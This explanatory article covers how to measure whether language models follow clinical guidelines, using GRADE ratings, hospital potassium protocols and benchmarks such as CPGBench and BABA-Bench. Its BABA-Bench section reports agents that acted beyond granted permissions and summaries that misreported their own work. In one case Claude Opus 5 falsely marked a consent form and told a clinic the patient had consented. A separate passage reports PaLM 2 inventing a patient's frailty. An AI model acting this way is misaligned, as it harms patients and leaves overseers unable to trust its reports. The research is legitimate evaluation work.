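# Measuring whether language models follow clinical guidelines

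## What it means for a model to follow a clinical guideline

A clinical guideline is a document in which an expert body recommends care for a defined group of patients, such as adults with asthma or people who have received a lung transplant. Clinicians use guidelines to decide which tests to run, which treatments to offer and when not to intervene. Some clinicians now also ask large language models for help with these decisions, and hospitals and companies are building the models into the software clinicians use. A model can get the medical facts right and still leave out a check that the guideline requires, or apply advice meant for a different patient. Tests of medical knowledge mostly miss this kind of error, so researchers have begun to measure it separately.

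### Guidelines and recommendations

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) gives the usual definition of guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", based on a systematic review of the evidence and a weighing of benefits and harms. A systematic review is a search for the studies that bear on one question, using methods the reviewers fix in advance. Medical specialty societies write many guidelines, and government bodies, disease advocacy groups, health plans and commercial companies write others. The Institute of Medicine found thousands of guidelines, which varied widely in quality and often conflicted with one another. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model "follows the guideline" without naming the guideline and its edition.

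Some documents that people call guidelines don't meet the definition. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 3,418 guidelines. It excludes consensus statements and position papers because these often rest on weaker evidence.

The most useful unit for measurement is the single recommendation, which names a population, an action, and usually something to compare the action with. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) advise panels to frame each question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). The panel then rates the strength of its recommendation and the certainty of the evidence, meaning how sure it is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a given range. Under GRADE, the most widely used rating system, certainty is high, moderate,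 low or very low, and a recommendation is either strong or conditional, and either for or against the action (GRADE Working Group, *What is GRADE?*).

The two ratings are related, though a panel judges them separately. In the version of the method described in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a panel recommends strongly when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and conditionally when the balance is closer. It rarely recommends strongly on low-certainty evidence. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant failure uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations, which almost all informed patients would follow, and "we suggest" for conditional ones, which most would follow but a substantial number would decline. When a recommendation is conditional, the clinician should help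 each patient choose. A model that offers an alternative treatment may therefore comply with a conditional recommendation but violate a strong one.

### From recommendation to protocol

A recommendation such as "Replace potassium in patients who are low" leaves open how low the potassium must be, how much to give, who may order it and when to test again. Hospitals settle these details in a protocol, which turns a guideline into definite steps, conditions and limits for a particular setting. Under NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Definition of Healthcare Decision-Making Support Tools* (2026), clinicians may depart from a guideline's recommendations for good reason, whereas a protocol is more binding and prescribes actions in sequence, with criteria and decision points.

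Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Nurse-Managed Electrolyte Protocol* (2024) shows how detailed a guideline can be. It lets nurses in intensive care replace potassium and other salts once a provider has ordered the protocol for a patient. The nurse first screens out patients who are on dialysis, have diabetic ketoacidosis or one of several other conditions, or have kidney function below 20 mL/min (roughly, the volume of blood the kidneys filter in a minute). Before each potassium order, the nurse also checks the phosphorus level, which determines whether the patient gets potassium chloride or potassium phosphate. A table then gives the dose. At a potassium level of 3.0 to 3.2 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L), for example, a patient on potassium chloride gets 60 mEq, by mouth or feeding tube if possible, and a repeat test with the next morning's blood work.

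These limits differ between institutions, and even between documents from the same institution. In a second Vanderbilt University Medical Center document, *Guidelines for Electrolyte Replacement*, which is a protocol despite its title, the kidney limit is 30 mL/min. For the same potassium level, it has three doses of 20 mEq, preferably into a vein, and an extra test straight after replacement. The hospital in *Safety of a Nurse-Driven Standardized Potassium Replacement Protocol in Critically Ill Patients* (2021) based its limit on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If creatinine was above 2 mg/dL, the nurse needed a physician's order. The study compared 46 patients above the limit with 99 at or below it and found no difference in how often potassium rose too high afterwards, but this happened in only five patients, so the comparison is weak. Even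 a convincing result would not have changed what counted as following the protocol until the hospital rewrote it.

Software developers also have to turn general advice into exact steps. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *SMART Guidelines* calls putting recommendations into digital systems "challenging, time-consuming, and prone to error". WHO's solution is a set of kits, described in its *SMART Base*, that restate each guideline as workflows, data items and decision rules that a computer can run.

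### Decision support, language models and retrieval

Clinical decision support means tools that give clinicians relevant knowledge and patient-specific information when they need it. The US government's introduction, *The Basics*, includes automatic alerts, standard order sets, and guidelines themselves. Chatbots are a recent addition. *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) describes one that draws on Mayo Clinic's medical knowledge base and covers more than 35 specialties. US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. One criterion, reproduced in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software should let professionals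 review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. What it learns about guidelines is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, along with what it learns from textbooks, superseded editions and the rules of other countries. An answer from memory may blend several of these sources, and the user cannot reliably tell which. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore give models the guideline's text when testing them. They argue that a model needs to reason from the text it receives because guidelines differ between regions and change as evidence accumulates.

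Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common way to supply that text. Developers first split documents into passages and index them, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index for the best-matching passages and adds them to the model's input alongside the question before the model answers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes such a system inside the patient records of a European university hospital, where it draws on patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and the medical literature. In five months of hospital-wide use, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation.

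RAG can fail at either stage. The search may return a passage that covers the wrong patients or comes from an old edition, or the model may receive the right passage and not apply it. To tell these failures apart, a researcher can bypass the search and give the model no guideline, the right passage, or an outdated edition. Each of these options is called a retrieval condition.

### Five things to measure

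*Factual accuracy* is whether the medical statements in an output are true. A scorer can check each statement separately. Omissions do not lower the score because they are not false statements.

*Decision accuracy* is whether the final diagnosis, treatment or order is the correct one. Only the end point counts, however the model arrived there.

*Guideline adherence* is whether the model's output agrees with what the applicable guideline recommends for the patient. It often covers more than the main decision. If the guideline recommends a drug and a follow-up test, a reply that recommends the right drug but omits the test is correct on treatment but only partly adherent. A reply can also adhere fully and still not recommend the best decision, when the patient is unusual enough that the best decision lies outside the guideline.

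*Step fidelity* is whether the model takes every required step, in the required order, and checks the conditions attached to each. Guideline adherence and step fidelity together make up *guideline fidelity*. Chen and colleagues use "pathway adherence" for something close to step fidelity, while Tan and colleagues use "adherence" for applying a recommendation in a conversation.

*Faithfulness to the source* means that the text in the model's input supports its output, even if that text is the wrong one to use. A model that copies a dose from a withdrawn protocol in its input is faithful, but the dose may be dangerously wrong.

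To score any of these, a researcher needs a patient case, usually a short written vignette, and an answer key. For step fidelity, the key is a reference path, the ordered steps that the guideline prescribes for that patient. Chen and colleagues have a language model rewrite each guideline as a tree, in which each fork is a clinical condition, each branch a possible finding, and each tip a final decision. Each route from root to tip is a reference path, and the model then writes a vignette about a patient who fits it. Clinicians can compare outputs with the key by hand, but large tests generally use a grader model, a second language model that scores them (often called an LLM judge).

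### A constructed example

The following case is constructed. It borrows numbers from Vanderbilt's nurse-managed protocol but simplifies it heavily, and nobody should treat a patient from it.

Suppose a guideline has this strong recommendation, based on moderate-certainty evidence: "In adults in intensive care with potassium below 4.0 mEq/L and adequate kidney function, we recommend potassium replacement and a repeat test." A hospital turns it into four steps:

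1. Check the latest potassium result. If it is 4.0 mEq/L or higher, stop.
2. Check kidney function. If it is below 20 mL/min, do not order potassium; call the physician.
3. Order the dose: 40 mEq of potassium chloride for a level of 3.3 to 3.9, or 60 mEq for 3.0 to 3.2, by mouth if the patient can swallow. Below 3.0, call the physician.
4. Order a repeat potassium test for the next morning.

The kidney check is there because the kidneys clear potassium from the blood. When they are failing, a routine potassium supplement can raise the level enough to disturb the heart's rhythm.

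The patient is a 58-year-old woman in intensive care who can take tablets. Her latest potassium is 3.1 mEq/L, and her chart shows kidney function of 65 mL/min. A model receives the chart and the protocol, along with a request for the next orders. It replies:

> This morning's potassium is 3.1 mEq/L, which is low. Order 60 mEq of potassium chloride by mouth, and repeat the potassium test tomorrow morning.

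| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Pass | The level is 3.1 mEq/L, and that is low |
| Decision accuracy | Pass | 60 mEq by mouth is the right order for this patient |
| Guideline adherence | Pass | She belongs to the group in the recommendation, and the reply includes both replacement and a repeat test |
| Step fidelity | Fail | Three of the four steps appear; the kidney check does not |
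| Faithfulness to the source | Pass | The chart and protocol support everything in the reply |

Since guideline fidelity needs both adherence and step fidelity, the reply fails on that too.

The pass for adherence is debatable. This guideline covers patients with adequate kidney function, and the woman happens to have it, so the care in the reply matches the recommended care. If the guideline had recommended kidney testing as a separate step, the missing check would have counted against adherence as well.

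A fair objection to the fail is that the model may have taken the 65 mL/min into account and left it out of a short answer. Scorers cannot tell from the reply alone, so they need a rule for what counts as taking a step. The natural rule is to count a step if it appears in the output or in a log of the system's actions. In one of their two test settings, Chen and colleagues have the model question a simulated patient, and they treat the sequence of questions as its path. The rule is strict on terse replies, but it suits clinical use, where users are supposed to be able to review the basis of the software's advice. A nurse who reads the answer above would have to open the chart to find out whether anyone has considered the patient's kidneys.

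### Which steps count, and in what order

A mandatory step applies to every patient who enters the protocol. Checking potassium is one. A conditional step applies only after a particular finding, such as calling the physician when kidney function is below 20 mL/min. For the woman in the example, leaving out that call is correct, and making it would add an unnecessary step. Most steps turn out to be conditional on something. A patient whose potassium is 4.2 mEq/L needs no kidney check, dose or repeat test under this protocol, and the reference path ends after the first step. (A conditional step has nothing to do with a conditional recommendation in GRADE, where the word means "weak".)

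Conditions need exact limits, which real documents don't always give. Under the dosing table in Vanderbilt's nurse-managed protocol, nurses notify the provider when potassium is 2.6 to 2.9 mEq/L, but the protocol's closing list of reasons to notify sets the limit at "less than 2.9". The two instructions conflict for a patient at exactly 2.9, so anyone writing an answer key has to choose between them.

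An optional step is one a clinician may take or skip. In the other Vanderbilt document, additional potassium chloride "may be warranted" for some patients already receiving potassium phosphate, so a model should not lose credit for omitting it. Preferences are harder to classify. In the constructed protocol, the dose is mandatory and giving it by mouth is preferred, so a model that orders an infusion for a patient who can swallow has completed the mandatory step in a less preferred way. Evaluators should decide before scoring starts whether that earns full, half or no credit.

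Order matters when one step depends on the result of another. Both checks have to come before the dose, because they determine whether to give it. A kidney check done after the patient has swallowed the tablets can't prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. *Intravenous electrolyte replacement for critically ill oncology patients* (England et al., 2026) describes an intensive care team that changed its record system to show nurses the latest electrolyte result before they give a replacement.

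The two checks can come in either order when the chart already holds both results. The blood sample for the repeat test must be taken after the dose, but a nurse can enter the order for the test at the same time as the dose, or a minute earlier. A scorer who accepts only the printed sequence would mark down correct replies.

The order of steps is harder to judge from a written answer than from a log of actions, which records the true order. Clinicians often write the conclusion first. For example, "Order 60 mEq by mouth; kidney function is adequate at 65 mL/min" mentions the kidney check second, but that doesn't suggest the check was done second. When only text is available, the scorer has to decide whether the order of the sentences reflects the order of the steps.

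## Why true statements and correct decisions do not show that the protocol was followed

In the constructed example, a model ordered the right dose of potassium without mentioning the patient's kidneys. Her kidneys worked well, so the omission did her no harm, but there are still two reasons to mark the reply down. The same omission would be dangerous for other patients, and factual and decision scores reflect a missing step only if it makes a statement false or a decision wrong.

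### Omissions leave every statement true

Factual accuracy covers only what a reply states, so a reply with ten true statements scores 100% and would still score 100% with nine of them removed. Saying less can even raise a model's score, because it leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

An evaluator can catch omissions by also scoring completeness, meaning how many of the items that belong in the reply appear in it. This requires a list of those items. For a treatment decision, the list will come mostly from the guideline, so the completeness score will measure guideline adherence.

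Omissions were common in an early test on real hospital cases. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Each model started with the patient's history and requested examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis and treatment plan. The records' terms of use prohibited sending them to outside companies, so the team tested only downloadable models, all built on Meta's Llama 2.

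Guidelines for all four diseases call for a physical examination, preferably as the first action. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98% of patients, OASST for 88% and WizardLM for 64%. Yet Llama 2 Chat had the lowest diagnostic accuracy of the three, 45.5% against 53.9% for WizardLM. Ranking these two by accuracy alone would therefore favor WizardLM, which skipped the examination for more than a third of its patients. OASST had the highest accuracy overall, but it requested pancreatic enzymes, a necessary test for pancreatitis, for only 57% of patients with the disease.

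The treatment plans are stronger evidence, because Hager and colleagues scored them only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly. Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 603 of the patients who had their appendix removed, and it recommended the operation for 97.5% of those 603. But the models often left out antibiotics for appendicitis and the follow-up colonoscopy that checks for colon cancer after diverticulitis. They rarely recommended bowel surgery for patients whose colon had perforated. A score based only on diagnosis would count all these cases as correct. The models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study still shows, on real cases, that a model can get the diagnosis right and leave out required care.

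### Knowing a recommendation and applying it

Such omissions might occur because the model never learned that the colonoscopy was due. Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark, CPGBench, to test knowledge of a recommendation separately from its use.

The benchmark's 3,418 guidelines date from 2015 to August 2025 and come from nine countries and regions and two international organizations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from them. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a simulated clinician applies it to a simulated patient. The researchers then gave two tasks to eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. In the detection task, the model reads the whole conversation, picks out any clinical recommendations and names the guidelines they come from. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation,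 and the model writes the next reply without being told to follow a guideline. GPT-4o then checks whether the output contains the target recommendation.

| Model | Recommendation detected | Guideline title named | Recommendation applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
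| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Every model detected more recommendations than it applied. Detection ranged from 71.1% to 89.6% and adherence from 21.8% to 63.2%, a difference Tan and colleagues call a "know-do" gap. The models named the right guideline title in only 3.6% to 29.7% of cases.

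The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the tasks differ in more than whether they test knowledge or behavior. In the detection task, the recommendation is in the text, so a careful reader who had never heard of the guideline could pick it out. The grader checks only for the target recommendation, so listing several others doesn't lower a model's score. In the adherence task, the model has to produce that one recommendation unprompted, in a single reply. Naming the title is arguably a better test of knowledge, since the title isn't in the conversation, and by that measure the models know much less than a reader would infer from the detection scores.

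The grader also treated partial matches differently in the two tasks. Clinicians and postgraduate medical students rescored 600 outputs from each task, and they could give half marks, which the grader could not. They did so for about 41% of the detection outputs and 44% of the adherence replies. The grader had passed about 80% of the half-right detections but only 43% of the half-right replies. Had it been as generous with the replies, the adherence rate in that sample would have been roughly 16 points higher. The average gap across the eight models is 37 points, so uneven grading may account for a good part of it, though not all. (The published agreement between grader and humans on adherence, a kappa of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, leaves out the half marks.)

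Comparing models on the same task avoids most of these problems. GPT-5 detected 79.5% of recommendations and Llama 3 8B detected 79.4%, but GPT-5 applied nearly three times as many. The detection scores alone would make the two models look equally good. This comparison is better evidence for measuring detection and application separately than the gap itself is.

Some unapplied recommendations are probably not errors, either. Some recommendations are conditional, and some only advise the clinician to "consider" an action. For example, a gambling guideline suggests considering brief motivational interviewing for people who are reluctant to seek help, but a reply that offers a different kind of support need not be wrong. A model may also ask a sensible question first and save its advice for the next turn, which is not part of the test. Clinicians checked 1,500 of the conversations and judged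 more than 92% fully suitable in every region, meaning that one could reasonably expect the recommendation in the next reply. That is a weaker judgment than saying a reply without it would be a mistake. The grader was also sometimes too lenient. It credited GPT-4o with following a recommendation for tebentafusp, a specific drug for melanoma of the eye, because the reply mentioned that immunotherapy might be an option.

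The doubt about errors is weaker for the 6,632 recommendations that Tan and colleagues class as safety-critical, where omission or delay could cause severe harm within hours or days. All eight models detected these more often than recommendations in general but applied them less often. GPT-5 applied 61% of them and Llama 3 8B applied 17%. A language model classified the recommendations and was told to count ambiguous ones as safety-critical, so the group probably includes some that are not. Even so, the best model failed to apply 39% of them, which is too many to explain by reasonable differences of opinion.

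CPGBench scores models on one recommendation at a time. A model could apply each recommendation and still take the steps of a protocol in the wrong order, or skip checking whether a recommendation applies.

### Correct decisions without the required check

Suppose a model follows the constructed potassium protocol but never checks kidney function, and 5% of patients have kidney function below the limit. The model is right about the other 95%, which would look good on most benchmarks, but all its errors fall on the patients the kidney check is meant to protect. A small test set may not reveal the problem. The chance that 20 randomly chosen patients include nobody below the limit is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, and in that case the model scores 100%.

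*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the records of 80 patients in Berlin with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A team of specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 of the patients and a replacement valve delivered through a catheter for the other 56. European guidelines base the choice on age, surgical risk, other illnesses and anatomy. A model that checked none of these and recommended the catheter for everyone would have agreed with the team on 70% of patients.

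Several models came close to always recommending the catheter. Given the original medical reports, all but one recommended it more often than the specialists had. Some reached fairly high accuracy, which Roeschl and colleagues attribute largely to the mix of patients. They relied instead on kappa, which would be zero for a model that always recommended the catheter. On the original reports, the language models' kappa ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, and a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart did better than all of them.

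Adding a summary of the guideline to the reports raised DeepSeek-R1's agreement from 0.22 to 0.40 but made little difference to the other models. Agreement rose much more when physicians replaced the reports with short summaries of the relevant facts, and it peaked at 0.63 when the models had both the case summaries and the guideline. Much of the models' difficulty was therefore in finding the facts that the guideline's conditions refer to. In one case PaLM 2, another of the models, had the guideline in its input and correctly stated that high surgical risk favors the catheter. It then made up severe frailty and an earlier heart operation for a 56-year-old man at very low risk, and recommended the catheter for him. The study is small, the reports were in German and the models are no longer current. It also used the specialists' choices as the answer key, although the study's own review of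 these choices found no substantial departures from the guidelines.

A grader who sees only the patient's case *x* and the final answer *y* assigns a score *s*(*x*, *y*). If two runs on the same patient both end with *y* = 60 mEq by mouth, but only one checks the kidneys, both receive the same score. The same is true whenever skipping a step leaves the answer unchanged. A panel of specialists could not tell the runs apart any better than a weak grader model could, because the two inputs are identical.

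Skipping the step can lower the average score only through the cases where it changes the answer. If those cases make up a share *p* of the test set, and each case scores 0 or 1, the average falls by at most *p*. In the potassium example, a model that never performs a mandatory safety check loses at most 5 percentage points.

Some test prompts let the grader see only the model's answer. The prompt that *MedGuideX* (2026) uses on a version of Hager's cases instructs the model to give "a single final diagnosis of the most severe pathology, with no further information." This is a reasonable way to measure diagnosis, but the output doesn't show whether the model considered the laboratory results or went by the symptoms alone. Chen and colleagues score accuracy and path separately. Graders need to see the path, but they may still overlook a gap in it, and researchers can test for this by deleting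 steps on purpose.

Evaluators can detect some skipped checks from answers alone by adding patients with failing kidneys to the test, ideally in pairs that differ only in the kidney result. If a model gives the same order for both patients in a pair, one order is wrong, which shows that the model ignored the result. Evaluators should do this where they can. But they need to know which checks the protocol requires before they can write the pairs, and the number of cases grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 kinds of patient. The method also can't detect the omission of steps that never affect the decision. For example, the repeat potassium test comes after the dose and has no bearing on what the dose should be, so a test of the dose alone would not reveal that the model had omitted it.

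### Steps that protect the patient only in order

Like the kidney check, any safeguard on an action that is hard to undo has to come before the action. If someone sends a patient's records to a clinic without consent, getting consent later doesn't reverse the disclosure. Yet the file will contain a consent form and the clinic will have the records, just as if the patient had consented first.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests for this kind of failure in agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps. The agents arrange care for patients, for example by getting a walker from a supplier. Each of the 47 simulated cases comes from a real one that professional patient advocates had reviewed. Software simulates the insurers, clinics, pharmacies and others that the agent has to deal with. Each time the agent acts, a program immediately checks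 that the agent has the necessary permission, has already confirmed the facts it uses, and is not doing anything the case prohibits. The scoring does not use a grader model.

Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but in 254 of those (28%) the agent broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 runs it lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it acted or sent a message without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. Some runs failed in more than one way. Vasudevan and colleagues also cite earlier work on a customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, in which between 27% and 78% of reported successes involved procedural violations.

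In one case, a patient wants a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid program. Claude Opus 5 asked for and got the patient's consent to contact the primary care office. It then ticked a box on the consent form stating that the patient had reviewed when the authorization ends and how to revoke it, though it had never raised either with the patient. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and member number, and said the patient had signed a consent for this. The patient had agreed only to contact with the primary care office. Across all the models, 16 runs of this case reached every required outcome, and all 16 included the same false statement on the form.

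Runs in which the agent broke a rule were longer, averaging 80 steps against 56 for the rest. This is partly because harder cases take longer, but when the researchers compared runs by the same model on the same case, the run with the broken rule still took six more steps on average. An evaluator therefore can't find the bad runs by looking for suspiciously short ones, as one might if agents broke rules to save effort.

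These rules concern consent, evidence and prohibited acts. They are not clinical guidelines, and Vasudevan and colleagues state that their benchmark does not measure clinical competence. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model that picks the right treatment has skipped a clinical check. The cases all come from one platform, and without a human baseline we don't know how often human advocates break the same rules. The result is still relevant to guideline adherence because it shows that current models, acting as agents, quite often break the procedure meant to protect the patient even when they get the right result. A program checked whether they followed the rules, rather than a person or a language model.

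There is less evidence on the order of clinical steps. A systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, describes a study of 138 cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Experts rated the agreement between ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the specialist team's as substantial, but the model differed from the team on the order of treatments and the choice of chemotherapy. A checklist of the right treatments would have detected the difference in chemotherapy but not the difference in order.

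### A path that people can review

The clinician who signs an order is responsible for it, and if they can't see any checks, they can only trust the model or repeat its work. This would matter even if the model never made a mistake, because the clinician couldn't know that in advance.

After something has gone wrong, investigators need to know which steps the system took. If a patient with failing kidneys receives potassium, the order reads the same whether the system never retrieved the kidney result or retrieved it but did not apply the limit on potassium. The hospital has to find out which happened, because the first failure calls for a fix to the search or the data connection, and the second for a change to the model or its instructions.

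Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* about an agent that diagnoses patients by requesting one examination or test at a time. The agent's record shows what it asked, observed and inferred at each stage, so people can trace an error to its source. Clinicians can also inspect and correct the written lessons it stores from past cases, whereas changes to a model's parameters are much harder to read.

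A path is useful only if it is accurate, though, and a model's account of its own work may not be. In BABA-Bench, reviewers who couldn't see the scores read the final summary of each run. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact figure is uncertain. A log of what the system retrieved and did is therefore better evidence of a step than the model's own report, which is all an evaluator has when there is only a written answer.

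Reviewing a model's reasoning also takes time. A nurse with a dozen patients won't study a page of reasoning for each potassium order, and full explanations may go unread even if the hospital requires them. One line giving the kidney result and its date would be enough for the nurse, and the hospital could keep the full log for investigators.

### Whether better models will make one score enough

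Models are improving quickly, and a capable enough model might do well on every measure. A hospital could then check decision accuracy alone, without writing reference paths.

Models' diagnostic accuracy has risen. In 2024, Hager and colleagues compared models with four doctors on 80 of the study's cases, giving both all the information at the start. Three German doctors in residency averaged 87.5% correct diagnoses, and an American hospitalist with 29 years of experience scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points below the doctors. By March 2026, Ren and colleagues reported 90.4% for their agent on the same 80 cases, slightly above the four doctors' average of 88.8%. The conditions differed, as Ren and colleagues point out, but in the doctors' favor, because the agent had to decide for itself which information to request.

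*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of Hager's group, describes a test that should be harder. It expands the four diseases to 19 and the 2,400 cases to 10,000. The agent must now name the exact item it wants, such as an examination of the abdomen or a troponin test, whereas the earlier setup returned the entire physical examination on request. The larger models still diagnosed 82% to 88% of cases correctly, compared with 45% to 55% for the Llama 2 models on the earlier test. A very small model, Qwen3.5 2B, managed 51.3%. The improvement in diagnosis doesn't establish that the newer models order every test the guidelines require.

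Some of the BABA-Bench results favor the objection. Among runs that reached every outcome, 11% broke a rule on the easiest cases and 45% did on the hardest, so a model that finds more cases easy might break fewer rules. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. These models could mostly follow a correct procedure once they had it. That is encouraging for systems that put a protocol into the model's input, although a route through a specific case gives the model much more than a general guideline would.

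Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes more often than any other model, in 81.6% of its runs, but it did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%, so more than a third of its successful runs broke a rule. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded less often, in 53.9% of runs, but broke a rule in only 14% of those successes. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes but tied for seventh when the rules also counted. With only 47 cases, the margins of error are wide, and the data can't separate the top six models on the score that combines outcomes and rules. They do show that the model with the best outcomes isn't necessarily the most careful about following the rules.

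A single model's adherence to procedure can also fall much more than its outcomes do. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced how much Muse Spark 1.2 reasons before acting, its rate of reaching the intended outcomes fell by 8.5 points, while its rate of reaching them without breaking a rule fell by 27 points. A hospital that made the same change to save money and tracked only outcomes would miss the larger drop.

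When Ren and colleagues removed their agent's ability to search clinical guidelines and the medical literature, its diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of only 0.9%. The models may already have known what the guidelines recommend, or these diagnoses may rarely depend on it. Either way, diagnostic accuracy was a poor indicator of whether the agent had a guideline to consult. The researchers had to analyze the agent's process separately to find out whether its investigations agreed with guidelines.

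Future models may well close the gap between outcomes and procedure, but evaluators would have to keep measuring both to know when they had, at least for protocols where a missed step can cause serious harm. The errors in BABA-Bench also look more like shared blind spots than the random slips that general improvement might be expected to reduce. When a model lacked a necessary permission in one run of a case, it usually lacked one in another run too. Permission failures were only somewhat less common when the agent had opened the guide to obtaining consent (29% of runs) than when it hadn't (39%). In seven of the hardest cases, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs, which a test of outcomes alone would have counted as successes, but none of those runs followed all the rules. Each of the seven cases contained one permission that almost every agent missed.

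## Turning a guideline into test cases

A model that never checks kidney function will still score well if few of the test patients have failing kidneys. Researchers can avoid this by building their cases from the guideline itself. They draw the guideline as a tree, list its paths, write at least one vignette for each path, and have clinicians check the results.

### Drawing the tree

Writing a test case starts with choosing one guideline, in one edition, for one region. Guidelines can support the same answer through different steps. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) shows this for British and Brazilian guidelines on when to use high-sensitivity troponin testing, a blood test for heart damage, in patients with chest pain. A model that followed one guideline would lose marks under an answer key based on the other, so the question should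 name the guideline or include its text. Pooling regions also hides differences. In the collection that Tan and colleagues assembled, 63% of the recommendations come from Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany and 1.8% from Japan, so readers can learn almost nothing about Japanese care from a model's average score.

Next, the author extracts the conditions and actions and puts them in order. This is easiest when the guideline contains a flowchart. *MedDM* (Li, Shi and Meng, 2023) collected flowcharts from about 5,000 medical documents and turned them into 1,202 decision trees. Language models can now also draft trees from prose, as one did for Chen and colleagues.

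The constructed potassium protocol makes a small tree. For patients who can swallow, it looks like this:

- Is potassium 4.0 mEq/L or higher?
  - Yes: stop. (Path 1)
  - No: is kidney function below 20 mL/min?
    - Yes: order no potassium and call the physician. (Path 2)
    - No: how low is the potassium?
      - Below 3.0: call the physician. (Path 3)
      - 3.0 to 3.2: order 60 mEq by mouth and a repeat test. (Path 4)
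      - 3.3 to 3.9: order 40 mEq by mouth and a repeat test. (Path 5)

Each path ends at its own tip, so there are as many paths as tips. A tree with no forks has one tip, and each fork with *b* branches adds *b* − 1 more. The forks here have two, two and three branches, so there are 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 paths. Four potassium ranges and two kidney ranges would give eight combinations, but the protocol does not use kidney function when potassium is normal, or the exact potassium level when the kidneys are failing.

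Drawing the tree also exposes gaps in the text. The protocol calls for a dose by mouth "if the patient can swallow" but doesn't say what to do if the patient can't. The test writer has to ask the hospital. Adding that fork to both dosing paths would bring the total to seven paths.

Each path then needs at least one vignette. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this, and it tends to produce too many patients who need nothing done. *MedGuideX* therefore requires its generated cases to cover every condition in a tree, and it limits how many may end without a diagnosis. Covering every path also changes the scores. Skipping the kidney check lowered a model's score by at most 5 points when 5% of patients had failing kidneys, but lowers it by 20 when each of the five paths has one vignette. The average then no longer estimates how often the model would be right on a ward, so evaluators should report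 results by path or reweight them by how common each kind of patient is.

The numbers within a path matter too. Suppose the patient on path 2 has failing kidneys and a potassium of 2.8. A model that skips the kidney check will still call the physician, because the level is below 3.0, and its answer will look correct. The missing check changes the outcome only if the potassium in the vignette is between 3.0 and 3.9.

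### Writing and checking the vignettes

A vignette has to contain every fact that its path through the guideline depends on, written as it would appear in a chart. For example, it should give kidney function as "14 mL/min" rather than "too low for potassium", so that the model has to apply the limit itself.

Real patient notes are often incomplete. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 physicians traced real notes through a US lung cancer guideline. When a note did not support a final recommendation, they recorded the furthest point it did support. Test writers can also deliberately leave a fact out of an invented vignette. If the kidney result is missing, for example, the correct next step is to get one, and ordering potassium is an error.

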